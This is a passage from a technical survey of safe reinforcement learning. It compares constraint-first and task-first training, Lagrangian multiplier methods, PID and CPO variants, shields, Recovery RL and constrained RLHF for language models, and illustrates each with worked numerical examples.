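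Tomilin and colleagues report the clearest failures of task-first training. They trained agents without constraints for half the available steps, then used the resulting networks to initialize several safe reinforcement learning algorithms. This did not help a robot that had to reach goals among hazards. For a robot arm reaching past obstacles, all but one of the algorithms ended over the cost limit, although an arm can satisfy this constraint by keeping still. The policy learned without constraints was apparently too hard to correct. Task-first training did help a two-legged robot walk between hazards, where ordinary training had made it too cautious. That robot's episodes ended when it fell, and its main reward included a bonus for staying upright, so learning the task also taught it to balance.

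### When each order should be expected to win

Some evidence also favours starting with caution. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses a sequence of practice tasks for an agent, starting with those where it incurs little cost and moving on to those where it earns a high reward. In a maze with hazards, an earlier method that considered only reward placed many early goals inside the hazards, so the agent had to enter them or fail. Koprulu and colleagues' method reached optimal performance with fewer violations during training than the alternatives. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing the two orders, but it changes which tasks the agent practises, and the agent learns from both reward and cost throughout. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes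 starting with a strict cost limit and loosening it, after observing that strict limits usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training.

None of these experiments compares the two orders directly, so the conditions below are inferred from all their results. Task-first training should do better when the agent can satisfy the constraint by doing nothing, violations during training do little harm, and a policy that has learned the task needs only small changes to comply. The robot arm in Tomilin and colleagues' experiment probably did not meet the last condition. Constraint-first training should do better when failure ends episodes before the agent can learn much about the task, as with the falls and dropped objects that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. It also has an advantage when violations during task training do serious harm or when many tasks share the same constraint. If the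 main reward already depends on survival, as it did for the two-legged robot, a separate safety stage may add little.

A direct test could use one simulated walking robot and three constraints. The first would limit motor effort. The second would forbid falls and end the episode when the robot fell. The third would also forbid falls, but the simulator would put the robot back on its feet. For each constraint, researchers would train one group of agents on the task first, one on the constraint first, and one on both from the start, using the same algorithm, total number of steps and final objective. The constraint-first agents would need a reward for movement, as in SaGui, because otherwise they could meet the effort limit by standing still, which would make that result trivial.

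The researchers would have to count violations in every stage and report the main reward separately from the cost. In Tomilin and colleagues' simulator, a run of 500 million steps with SAC took 41 minutes on a reaching task. At that speed, 90 runs, ten for each of the nine combinations, would take about two and a half days on one graphics processor. If the inference is correct, task-first training should do better under the effort limit, and constraint-first training should do better when falls end the episode. If constraint-first training helps mainly by keeping episodes going, its advantage should shrink or disappear in the condition where the robot gets back up.

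## Comparison with Lagrangian methods

Constraint-first and task-first training fix in advance when the agent learns about the cost. A Lagrangian method trains on the main reward and the cost together, and adjusts their relative weight according to how far the agent is from its cost limit. It is the usual alternative to a separate safety goal, and some of the methods described above also include one.

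### From a cost limit to a learned penalty

In a CMDP, the agent maximises the main return $J_r$ while keeping the cost $J_c$ at or below a limit $d$. The Lagrangian combines the two in one expression with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right).$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses $\lambda$ to make this expression as small as possible. If the policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative and the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_r$. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can push the expression down without end by raising $\lambda$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit:

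$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \max_{\pi:\, J_c(\pi) \le d} J_r(\pi).$$

Algorithms look for this policy by alternating two small steps. With $g$ and $h$ again the directions that raise the main return and lower the cost fastest, the updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon\,(g + \lambda h), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\right\}.$$

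The first step trains the policy on the penalised reward, with $\lambda$ as the penalty weight, and the second adjusts $\lambda$. The following example shows four possible measurements, with a limit of 25, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.05 and $\lambda$ starting at zero.

| Measured cost | Cost minus limit | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 55 | 30 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
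| 40 | 15 | +0.75 | 4.25 |
| 20 | −5 | −0.25 | 4.0 |

The cost falls from 65 to 40 over the first three measurements, yet the multiplier more than doubles because it adds up every past excess. Once the agent meets the limit, the multiplier barely drops. At a steady cost of 20, it would need another eight updates to return to 2.0. Until then, the agent trains under a penalty that suits its earlier, riskier behaviour, so it may become more cautious than the limit requires. When the multiplier eventually comes down, the agent takes more risks, and the cost can exceed the limit again.

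If the limit $d$ is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because costs are never negative and so $J_c - d$ is never negative. The same four measurements would raise it to 9.0. Even a long run of episodes with zero cost would leave it there, and any later accident would raise it further. This may be why the Lagrangian method in Ganai and colleagues' tests earned almost no reward. A designer can cap the multiplier or allow a small positive cost, but then has to choose the value of the cap or the allowed cost.

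### What strong duality guarantees

The alternating updates train a policy for the current multiplier and then adjust the multiplier. This corresponds to minimising over $\lambda$ on the outside and maximising over policies on the inside, the reverse of the order in the problem above. Swapping the order can change the optimal value, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon et al., 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly under the limit.

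Bista's exercise shows what this means. One policy has a return of 90 at a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 at a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Suppose these two policies and mixtures of them are the only options. For a given multiplier, the highest value of the Lagrangian is the larger of

$$90 - 4\lambda \quad \text{and} \quad 70 + 3\lambda.$$

The larger of the two has its minimum, about 78.6, at $\lambda = 20/7$, where they are equal. The best mixture within the limit has the same return, so the gap is zero. If the agent could not mix policies, its best return within the limit would be 70 and the gap would be about 8.6.

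The proof uses the same kind of mixing. Paternain and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies lie in between. The best return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and the right multiplier is its slope. In the example, raising the cost limit by one unit raises the best return by about 2.9 units, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained problems are no harder than ordinary ones, apart from finding the multipliers.

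However, the theorem does not cover a limit of zero, since no policy can have a cost below it. For bans on failure in deterministic environments, Massiani and colleagues' result on finite penalties applies instead. The theorem also concerns the value of the best policy, not how to find it. At $\lambda = 20/7$, both of Bista's policies and every mixture of them have the same penalised return, so maximising that return does not identify the right mixture. An agent that always adopts whichever policy has the higher penalised return would switch back and forth between them. The multiplier would rise by $4\alpha$ after each update with the risky policy and fall by $3\alpha$ after each update with the cautious one, so the agent would follow the risky policy in three updates out of seven. Its average cost over training would be 8, but its final policy would have a cost of either 12 or 5.

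Neural networks add an approximation error. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$, the frequencies of states and actions differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 1 and the largest possible difference is 2, so the bound guarantees little over long horizons. The duality gap can also reappear if the constraint has to hold for a whole range of possible dynamics, as it might for a robot that trains in an inaccurate simulator. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is positive and disappears only when the range shrinks to a single model.

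### RCPO and the search for a weight

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, which adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to ordinary actor-critic training. A single critic learns the value of the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, and the policy learns from this critic. RCPO updates the multiplier using the actual constraint, measured over complete episodes. The constraint can therefore be a quantity that a critic cannot learn step by step, such as the probability of a crash, while the discounted cost only guides the policy towards satisfying it.

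Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint if the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The proof also assumes that every policy at a local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the constraint. In their example, a robot has a limit on average motor torque, and using no torque is such a minimum. The assumption is therefore easy to satisfy when doing nothing is safe, but the theorem does not guarantee that the final policy will be any more useful than doing nothing.

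In the RCPO experiments, six simulated robots had to keep their average torque below 25 per cent. The table gives the final reward, with torque in brackets, for RCPO and for agents with fixed penalty weights.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 17 (32.8%) | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
| Walker | 3,364 (24.6%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%) |
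| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) | 606 (24.3%) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | 0 (13.9%) | −2 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

A weight of 0.1 was too high for the half-cheetah, which earned nothing, and too low for the swimmer and the humanoid, which stayed over the limit. RCPO ended below the limit or within two percentage points of it on every robot. Its results were good except on the walker, which earned only 592. With no penalty, the walker met the limit and earned 3,364, so an ideal multiplier would have ended near zero. Possibly the multiplier rose early in training, while the walker was still using too much torque, and the policy never recovered.

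### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the multiplier as the output of a controller that has to hold the cost at its limit. The ordinary update is integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error and therefore lags behind the cost. They added two terms that engineers routinely use to correct this:

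$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right\}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I$ is the running sum of $\Delta$, kept at or above zero, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term $K_P\,\Delta$ responds to the present error, and the derivative term $K_D\,\partial$ responds to a rising cost. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the ordinary method. The next table shows the result of applying $K_I = 0.05$ and $K_P = 0.1$ to the four measurements from the first example.

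| Measured cost | Integral term only | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 55 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 4.25 | 5.75 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The proportional term makes the penalty strong at once and lets it start to fall while the cost is still over the limit. If the cost then rose from 20 to 24, a derivative term with $K_D = 0.1$ would add 0.4 to the multiplier before the agent had broken the limit. Neither term fully solves the problem of a zero limit, because the integral term still cannot fall.

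Stooke and colleagues also gave the reward and the cost separate critics, because a single critic like RCPO's is out of date whenever the multiplier changes. The agent then has a learning target for the cost alone, as in several of the methods described earlier. They also divided the policy gradient by $1 + \lambda$ so that large multipliers would not cause huge updates. This gives the main reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 20 per cent at $\lambda = 4$ and 1 per cent at $\lambda = 99$. If the multiplier could only rise, the main reward would gradually lose its influence on training.

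In most of the Safety Gym environments tested, the ordinary Lagrangian method made the cost oscillate or overshoot its limit. Raising $K_I$ removed the oscillations but reduced the return, because the multiplier then swung between extremes and the agent often trained on only one of its two objectives. Adding proportional control kept returns high and reduced the total cost above the limit in all four environments where it was tested systematically, as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1. In a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot, adding derivative control prevented the remaining overshoot.

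The right settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but the best Lagrange multiplier is ten times larger, so the controller needs ten times the gains to behave the same way. Stooke and colleagues scaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, which made training runs nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

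*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after a lot of tuning. In its car navigation task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control and 64 without. A multiplier can therefore control the average cost and still leave rare, very costly episodes. The paper's own method, which lets the agent observe how much of its cost budget is left, had an average cost of 0.2 and earned only slightly less reward.

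Papers from 2026 still describe oscillation as a problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reduces violations by up to 74 per cent in simulated tasks. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control gives the designer more settings to tune. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that oscillations get worse when a network learns a separate multiplier for each state, as in RCRL, partly because the network can spread a high penalty from a hazard to the safe states around it.

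Errors in cost estimates can also move a multiplier in the wrong direction. Agents that learn from stored experience usually update the multiplier from a cost critic's predictions. If the limit is 10, the true cost is 15 and the critic predicts 8, the multiplier falls even though the agent is breaking the limit. Li and colleagues, who proposed COX-Q, explain that this kind of training favours underestimates of cost because the policy learns to choose actions for which the critic's prediction is too low. They cite this as a reason why ordinary and PID multipliers often fail to enforce limits in such agents.

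### Lagrangian baselines and CPO in Safety Gym

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO to avoid the violations that occur while a multiplier adjusts. CPO has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the next policy satisfies

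$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region and $\epsilon_c$ measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in any one state. This bound can be very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140, although a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 with this discount.

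Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with Lagrangian methods when they released Safety Gym in 2019. They added Lagrange multipliers to PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms for training policies, and set a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table shows averages over 18 environments with three training runs each, relative to PPO without constraints. Violation is how far the final cost exceeded the limit, and the cost rate covers all of training.

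| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit and CPO did not, which contradicted the 2017 paper. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and suggest that the new environments were harder than those in earlier tests. They tuned each method by hand and caution that they may not have found its best settings. A later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), also found Lagrangian methods safer than CPO and related methods, although the Lagrangian methods had trouble learning the task with robot arms.

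Some of this safety came from agents that had learned very little. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a relative return of zero and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05, although the robot learned to walk well when trained without constraints. The ranking also depends on the limit. In Wagner and colleagues' tests with a limit of zero, CPO had a higher share of safe episodes than TRPO-Lagrangian on six of seven tasks. The Safety Gym ranking is therefore a poor guide when constraints forbid every violation.

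### How a separate safety goal compares

A Lagrangian method is the better choice when the designer wants a specific positive cost limit. Its integral term keeps adjusting the multiplier until the average cost matches the limit or the agent stays within the limit without a penalty. An agent trained to minimise cost is not trained to stop at a limit such as 25, and the threshold in SQRL's safety critic does not correspond to a particular total cost. The Lagrangian method loses this advantage when the limit is zero, and its multiplier can no longer fall.

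The Lagrangian agent is at a disadvantage during training because its multiplier usually starts at or near zero and rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change slowly, and Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Ray and colleagues add that agents without stored experience have to keep encountering danger to learn about it. SaGui's student can stay within the limit from the start because its guide has already been trained, but a fair comparison has to include the guide's violations.

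Both approaches require tuning. A multiplier replaces the penalty weight with a step size, a starting value and perhaps two more gains, all of which depend on the scale of the reward. A safety critic that learns only from failures does not depend on the reward, but the designer has to choose its discount and threshold and build a practice environment that includes the dangers of the real task.

A critic may also be easier to reuse in a new task than a multiplier, which weights cost against the reward of one particular task. If a robot that has learned to fetch parcels has to sweep the floor instead, the old multiplier is at best a starting value, but a critic that predicts collisions may still be accurate. Ray and colleagues recommend testing this kind of transfer in Safety Gym by keeping the safety requirements and changing the task. They warn that an agent may forget its safe behaviour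 when its objective changes. Keeping the critic or the guide in use reduces this risk.

Lagrangian methods have the more general theoretical result about the best achievable return, but it concerns an average cost and does not cover the intermediate policies during training. Wendl and colleagues' guarantee for SOOPER covers every training episode but requires a safe policy to begin with.

### Using both together

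The two approaches can also complement each other, as in SQRL and SaGui. In both methods, the safety phase provides knowledge about danger, and a multiplier sets how much weight that knowledge has during the task.

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, go further and calculate the weight directly from the safety critic. In each state, they multiply the main objective by $e^{-\kappa Q_c}$ and the cost objective by $w\,Q_c$, where $Q_c$ is the critic's prediction of future violations. The ratio of the two works like a separate multiplier for every state and action:

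$$\lambda(s,a) = w\,Q_c(s,a)\,e^{\kappa Q_c(s,a)}.$$

With $w = 1$ and $\kappa = 5$, this is about 0.16 where the predicted risk is 0.1 and about 44 where it is 0.8. The agent therefore shifts its focus from the task to safety as the predicted risk rises, without waiting for an average cost to build up.

Zhou and colleagues found that this worked best when combined with a recovery policy trained at the same time as the task policy. In a task where a four-legged robot had to avoid moving obstacles, the combination reduced collisions by 33 per cent, and in simulated driving it at least halved violations, without much loss of reward. They suggest that enforcing constraints in two different ways makes one constraint less likely to dominate another.

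### Making the task one of the constraints

When there are many constraints, they can also outweigh the task. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and not running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With two requirements, two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did the task well, but with all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

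They then gave each requirement its own multiplier and a cost of 1 on every step where the agent broke the rule. The limit is then simply a frequency, such as 1 per cent of steps in lava, which a designer can choose without first running an agent to find out what costs are typical. To keep the multipliers from growing without bound, Roy and colleagues made all the weights add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

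Training adjusts each $z_k$ but keeps $a_0$ fixed, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight of the main reward. If $a_0 = 0$ and there are three requirements whose $z_k$ have each risen to 3, $\lambda_0$ is only 1.6 per cent. The agent then learns almost nothing about the task until it has satisfied the requirements.

Their remedy is to add a success constraint, which requires the agent to complete the task at some minimum rate, so an inactive policy also breaks a constraint. The constraint's multiplier rises while the agent keeps failing at the task. If its $z$ also reached 3 in the example, success would have a weight of about 25 per cent, the same as each of the other requirements. This reverses the idea of an auxiliary safety goal, because the extra goal protects the task from the constraints. However, the success signal is sparse, so it may not help much on a task that the agent almost never completes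 by chance.

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) remove the main reward and train a robot with six extendable, wheeled legs to stand up using only five kinds of constraint. The robot had to end in the right pose and with its body level, without falling, hitting the floor with its body or swinging its legs faster than 2 radians per second. The multipliers set the balance between these requirements. The robot cannot satisfy them by lying still, because the pose constraint describes the task itself. With no main reward, every policy that meets all the constraints is equally good, which is acceptable here because the designer only wants the robot to stand up safely.

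The last three constraints have a limit of zero, so their multipliers can never decrease. This probably does less harm than it would in an ordinary CMDP, since the pose multipliers also keep rising until each joint is within a thousandth of a radian or metre of its target. In simulation the robot reached the upright pose, and the policy worked on the real robot without further training. Policies trained on five hand-written rewards did not reach the pose. But those rewards contained only a term for the pose and a fixed penalty for falling, and Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that every reward would have failed.

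### Constrained training of language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, separates preferences about helpfulness from preferences about harm. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. The language model learns to maximise the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score under a limit. Two successors to Safe RLHF enforce this limit differently.

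*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) trains a model under a stricter limit than required, then tests it on held-out prompts. The method returns no model unless the test shows with high confidence that the average cost is within the real limit. This guards against ending training at a point where the multiplier has left the model over the limit. However, the test depends on the accuracy of the cost model, and a low average can still include some very harmful answers.

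Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged. They use sampled answers to a small set of prompts to find a single multiplier, then choose among new answers by their reward minus the multiplier times their cost. In their formulation, the expected cost never increases as the multiplier rises, so they can find the multiplier by binary search, without the oscillations of alternating updates. A developer can change the cost limit by repeating this search with the same language, reward and cost models.

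## Comparison with shielding

A Lagrange multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, and a separate safety goal changes which actions the agent prefers. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces it if it is unsafe. An agent with a shield can therefore be safe before it has learned anything, but only if someone has already worked out which actions are unsafe.

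### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is a set of rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A rule might require that a water tank never run dry, or that a valve stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The abstraction is a simplified model with finitely many states. It describes what can happen after each action but not how likely each outcome is, and it can omit anything that does not affect safety.

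Suppose a robot stands on square A of a grid. Two squares of ice, B and C, lie to its east, followed by a pit, D. The specification is that the robot never enters the pit. On ice, the robot slides one square further east at every step, whatever it tries to do. It now proposes to move east onto B, which does not itself violate the specification.

To find out whether this move is safe, the algorithm treats the problem as a game against an opponent who controls everything except the robot's actions. It works backwards from the pit. From C, every action leads to D, so C is lost. From B, every action leads to C, so B is lost too. From A, the robot can wait or go north onto solid floor, so A is safe. The states that remain form the winning region $W$, which is the viability kernel of the abstraction. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the robot in this region:

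$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every next state that the abstraction permits is in } W\}.$$

On square A, the allowed actions are waiting and going north. A shield placed before the agent gives it this list to choose from. If the agent proposes "east", a shield placed after it carries out an allowed action instead, such as "north". The agent can also rank its actions, for example east, wait, north, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked allowed one, here waiting. An advantage of placing the shield after the agent is that it also works with a policy already trained without a shield.

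### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation of the specification, as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction permits. If the map wrongly shows C as solid floor, the algorithm treats C as a place where the robot can stop, and the shield lets the robot step onto the ice. The proof does not cover this case, because the game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent.

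They also prove that the shield interferes as little as the abstraction allows, but this can still be quite a lot. Suppose the ice carries the robot east only once in 1,000 steps, and otherwise the robot can walk back. Stepping onto B and straight back then has about a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the pit, but the shield blocks it because the abstraction contains no probabilities. Blocking it is appropriate for an absolute ban, but not for a cost limit that permits some risk.

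The abstraction can be much simpler than the task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre hot water tank and has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. The shield needs only the level, the possible flow rates and how long the valve has been in its current position. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in. To prevent an overflow, the shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The game for this problem has 602 states, and the algorithm built the shield in under a second.

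In the experiments, shielded agents never violated their specifications. They learned the water tank task much faster than unshielded agents, and also learned to drive a simulated car around a block faster. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield made no difference to the score. These environments had simple safety rules. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that the computation needed to build this kind of shield grows exponentially with the number of states in the abstraction, so the method suits only small, discrete problems.

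### Correcting an action by a small optimisation

If actions are continuous, such as speeds or steering angles, a shield can look for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{a'} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a' - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a' \text{ being safe in state } s.$$

Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, from 2018, is an approximate version. As *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, it treats the cost as a linear function of the action, which makes the optimisation a small quadratic program. With a single constraint, the solution is a simple formula. If the predicted cost is $c_0 + k \cdot a$ and the limit is $w$, the layer changes an unsafe action to

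$$\tilde a = a - \frac{c_0 + k \cdot a - w}{|k|^2}\,k.$$

Suppose a robot proposes a forward speed of 1 and a sideways speed of 0.4. The predicted cost is 0.1 plus half the forward speed, or 0.6, and the limit is 0.4. The formula reduces the forward speed to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. This changes the agent's action as little as possible, but its safety depends on the accuracy of the linear prediction. Krasowski and colleagues therefore class the safety layer among methods without hard guarantees, which may occasionally miss an unsafe action.

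Projection also makes learning harder. In the example, all proposals with the same sideways speed and a forward speed above 0.6 lead to the same movement and return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two ways of training with a projection. If the projection is part of the environment, the critic has to learn from experience that all these proposals are equally good. If it is part of the policy, the training algorithm calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one. For these proposals, the executed forward speed does not change, so the agent gets no signal to propose a lower speed.

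Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both versions have the same optimal values, so the choice between them affects learning but not the best attainable result. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy. A common remedy is to penalize the agent in proportion to the size of the correction. A proposed speed of 1 would then incur four times the penalty of a speed of 0.7, giving the agent a reason to slow down. With such remedies, putting the projection in the policy worked, on a range of tasks, as well as or better than putting it in the environment.

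### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) replaces the formal model with a safety critic like SQRL's. When the critic's estimate of future violations is above a threshold, a recovery policy takes over, as in TU-Recovery. The task policy learns only from the main reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's estimate. The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, which the researchers produced in the navigation tasks by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. Both then keep learning while the agent practises the task. The recovery policy is either a neural network that chooses actions directly or a planner that uses a learned model of the environment.

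The Recovery RL paper tested its method on six simulated tasks, including navigating mazes and pulling a block out from among others without toppling any. The comparison methods included SQRL, RCPO, a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty. All the methods with a safety critic used the same one, trained on the same recordings, so the experiments mainly tested how best to use it. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was between 2 and 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images, the ratio was three times as high.

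This ratio is very sensitive to rare accidents. Thananjeyan and colleagues add 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so an agent with 500 successes and no violations scores 501, while one with 500 successes and nine violations scores about 50. Recovery RL still does better on most tasks when successes and violations are compared separately. In the block task, for instance, the planning version had the most successes and the fewest violations. But when an arm also moved through the workspace, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the next best method.

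The ratio also excludes violations in the recordings, which made up 363 of the 20,000 steps recorded for the block task. Recovery RL still performed well with only 1,000 recorded steps, but much worse without any training on recordings. Stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task did much less harm than skipping this training, which supports learning about safety first.

### Why a learned critic loses the guarantee

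A critic with a threshold filters actions as a formal shield does, but it makes different errors. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a formal check may reject a safe action but never approves an unsafe one. A critic estimates risk from limited examples and can make either error. If it approves 1 per cent of unsafe actions and the agent proposes ten unsafe actions per episode, about one gets through every ten episodes. The agent may even learn to prefer the unsafe actions that the critic approves if they lead to a higher reward.

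The recovery policy can fail as well. In the block task, it was already in control when at least 95 per cent of Recovery RL's violations occurred. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, perhaps too late, and the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger every time and a better recovery policy would not have helped.

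In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues (2025) show that a separate check can restore the guarantee. They trained a fallback policy and a critic for a simulated car that had to stay inside a walled area, then tested two shields. The first relied on the critic's estimate. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and approved the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. In two tasks with five training runs each, the first shield allowed some violations and the second allowed none.

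The simulation check is reliable even if the fallback policy is poor, because it rejects any action that the fallback cannot make safe. But it needs an accurate simulator while the agent is acting, and a state that is known to be safe. A car surrounded by fixed obstacles is safe once it stops, but stopping does not guarantee safety for a walking robot, which may fall if it stops in the middle of a step.

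### Recording a replaced action

When a shield replaces an action, the training data can contain either the action the agent proposed or the shield's replacement. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. The table applies them to the case where the robot on square A proposed "east" and the shield replaced it with "north".

| Option | Action recorded | Reward recorded | What the agent learns about "east" |
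|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | East | Reward for going north | It is as good as north |
| Penalty | East | Reward for going north, minus a penalty | It is worse than north |
| Safe action | North | Reward for going north | Nothing |
| Both | East and north, separately | With the penalty for east, without it for north | It is worse than north |

With the naive option, the agent has no reason to prefer "north" to "east". This is harmless while the shield is in place, but without it the same policy may send the robot into the pit. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield has to stay on after training, even if the agent was penalised for unsafe proposals, because nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids them.

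Recording only the executed action can also stop the agent from learning the task. Recovery RL uses the naive option, and when Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the executed action instead, the agent rarely succeeded in the block task. They attribute this to the task policy never connecting its proposed action with the outcome, so it may keep proposing the same unsafe action.

Krasowski and colleagues compared all four options on a simulated drone that had to hover in place, averaging the results over five learning algorithms with ten runs each. The penalty option earned the highest reward and needed the fewest interventions, whether the shield chose a random safe action or the closest one. It also did better than training without a shield. The naive option worked much worse with the closest safe action than with a random one, as expected from action aliasing. Recording the executed action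 helped when the shield chose the closest safe action but hurt when it chose a random one, possibly because a random replacement is less like what the policy would have done.

Penalties for unsafe proposals did not help in every experiment. On the larger of Alshiekh and colleagues' two grids, the agent that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty found the best path. Agents that received penalties, or that proposed only one action at a time, settled on worse paths. Both sets of experiments used simple tasks, so they do not establish a general rule.

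### When a shielded agent finds the best safe policy

Researchers have often assumed that a shield limits how well an agent can eventually perform. Oh and colleagues prove that this is not so if the shield is perfect. A perfect shield $\phi$ turns every proposed action $a$ into a safe one and leaves safe actions alone:

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

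Here an action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside the true viability kernel. The theorem treats the shield as part of the environment and uses the naive option for recording. The best return in this shielded environment is then the same as the best return of any safe policy:

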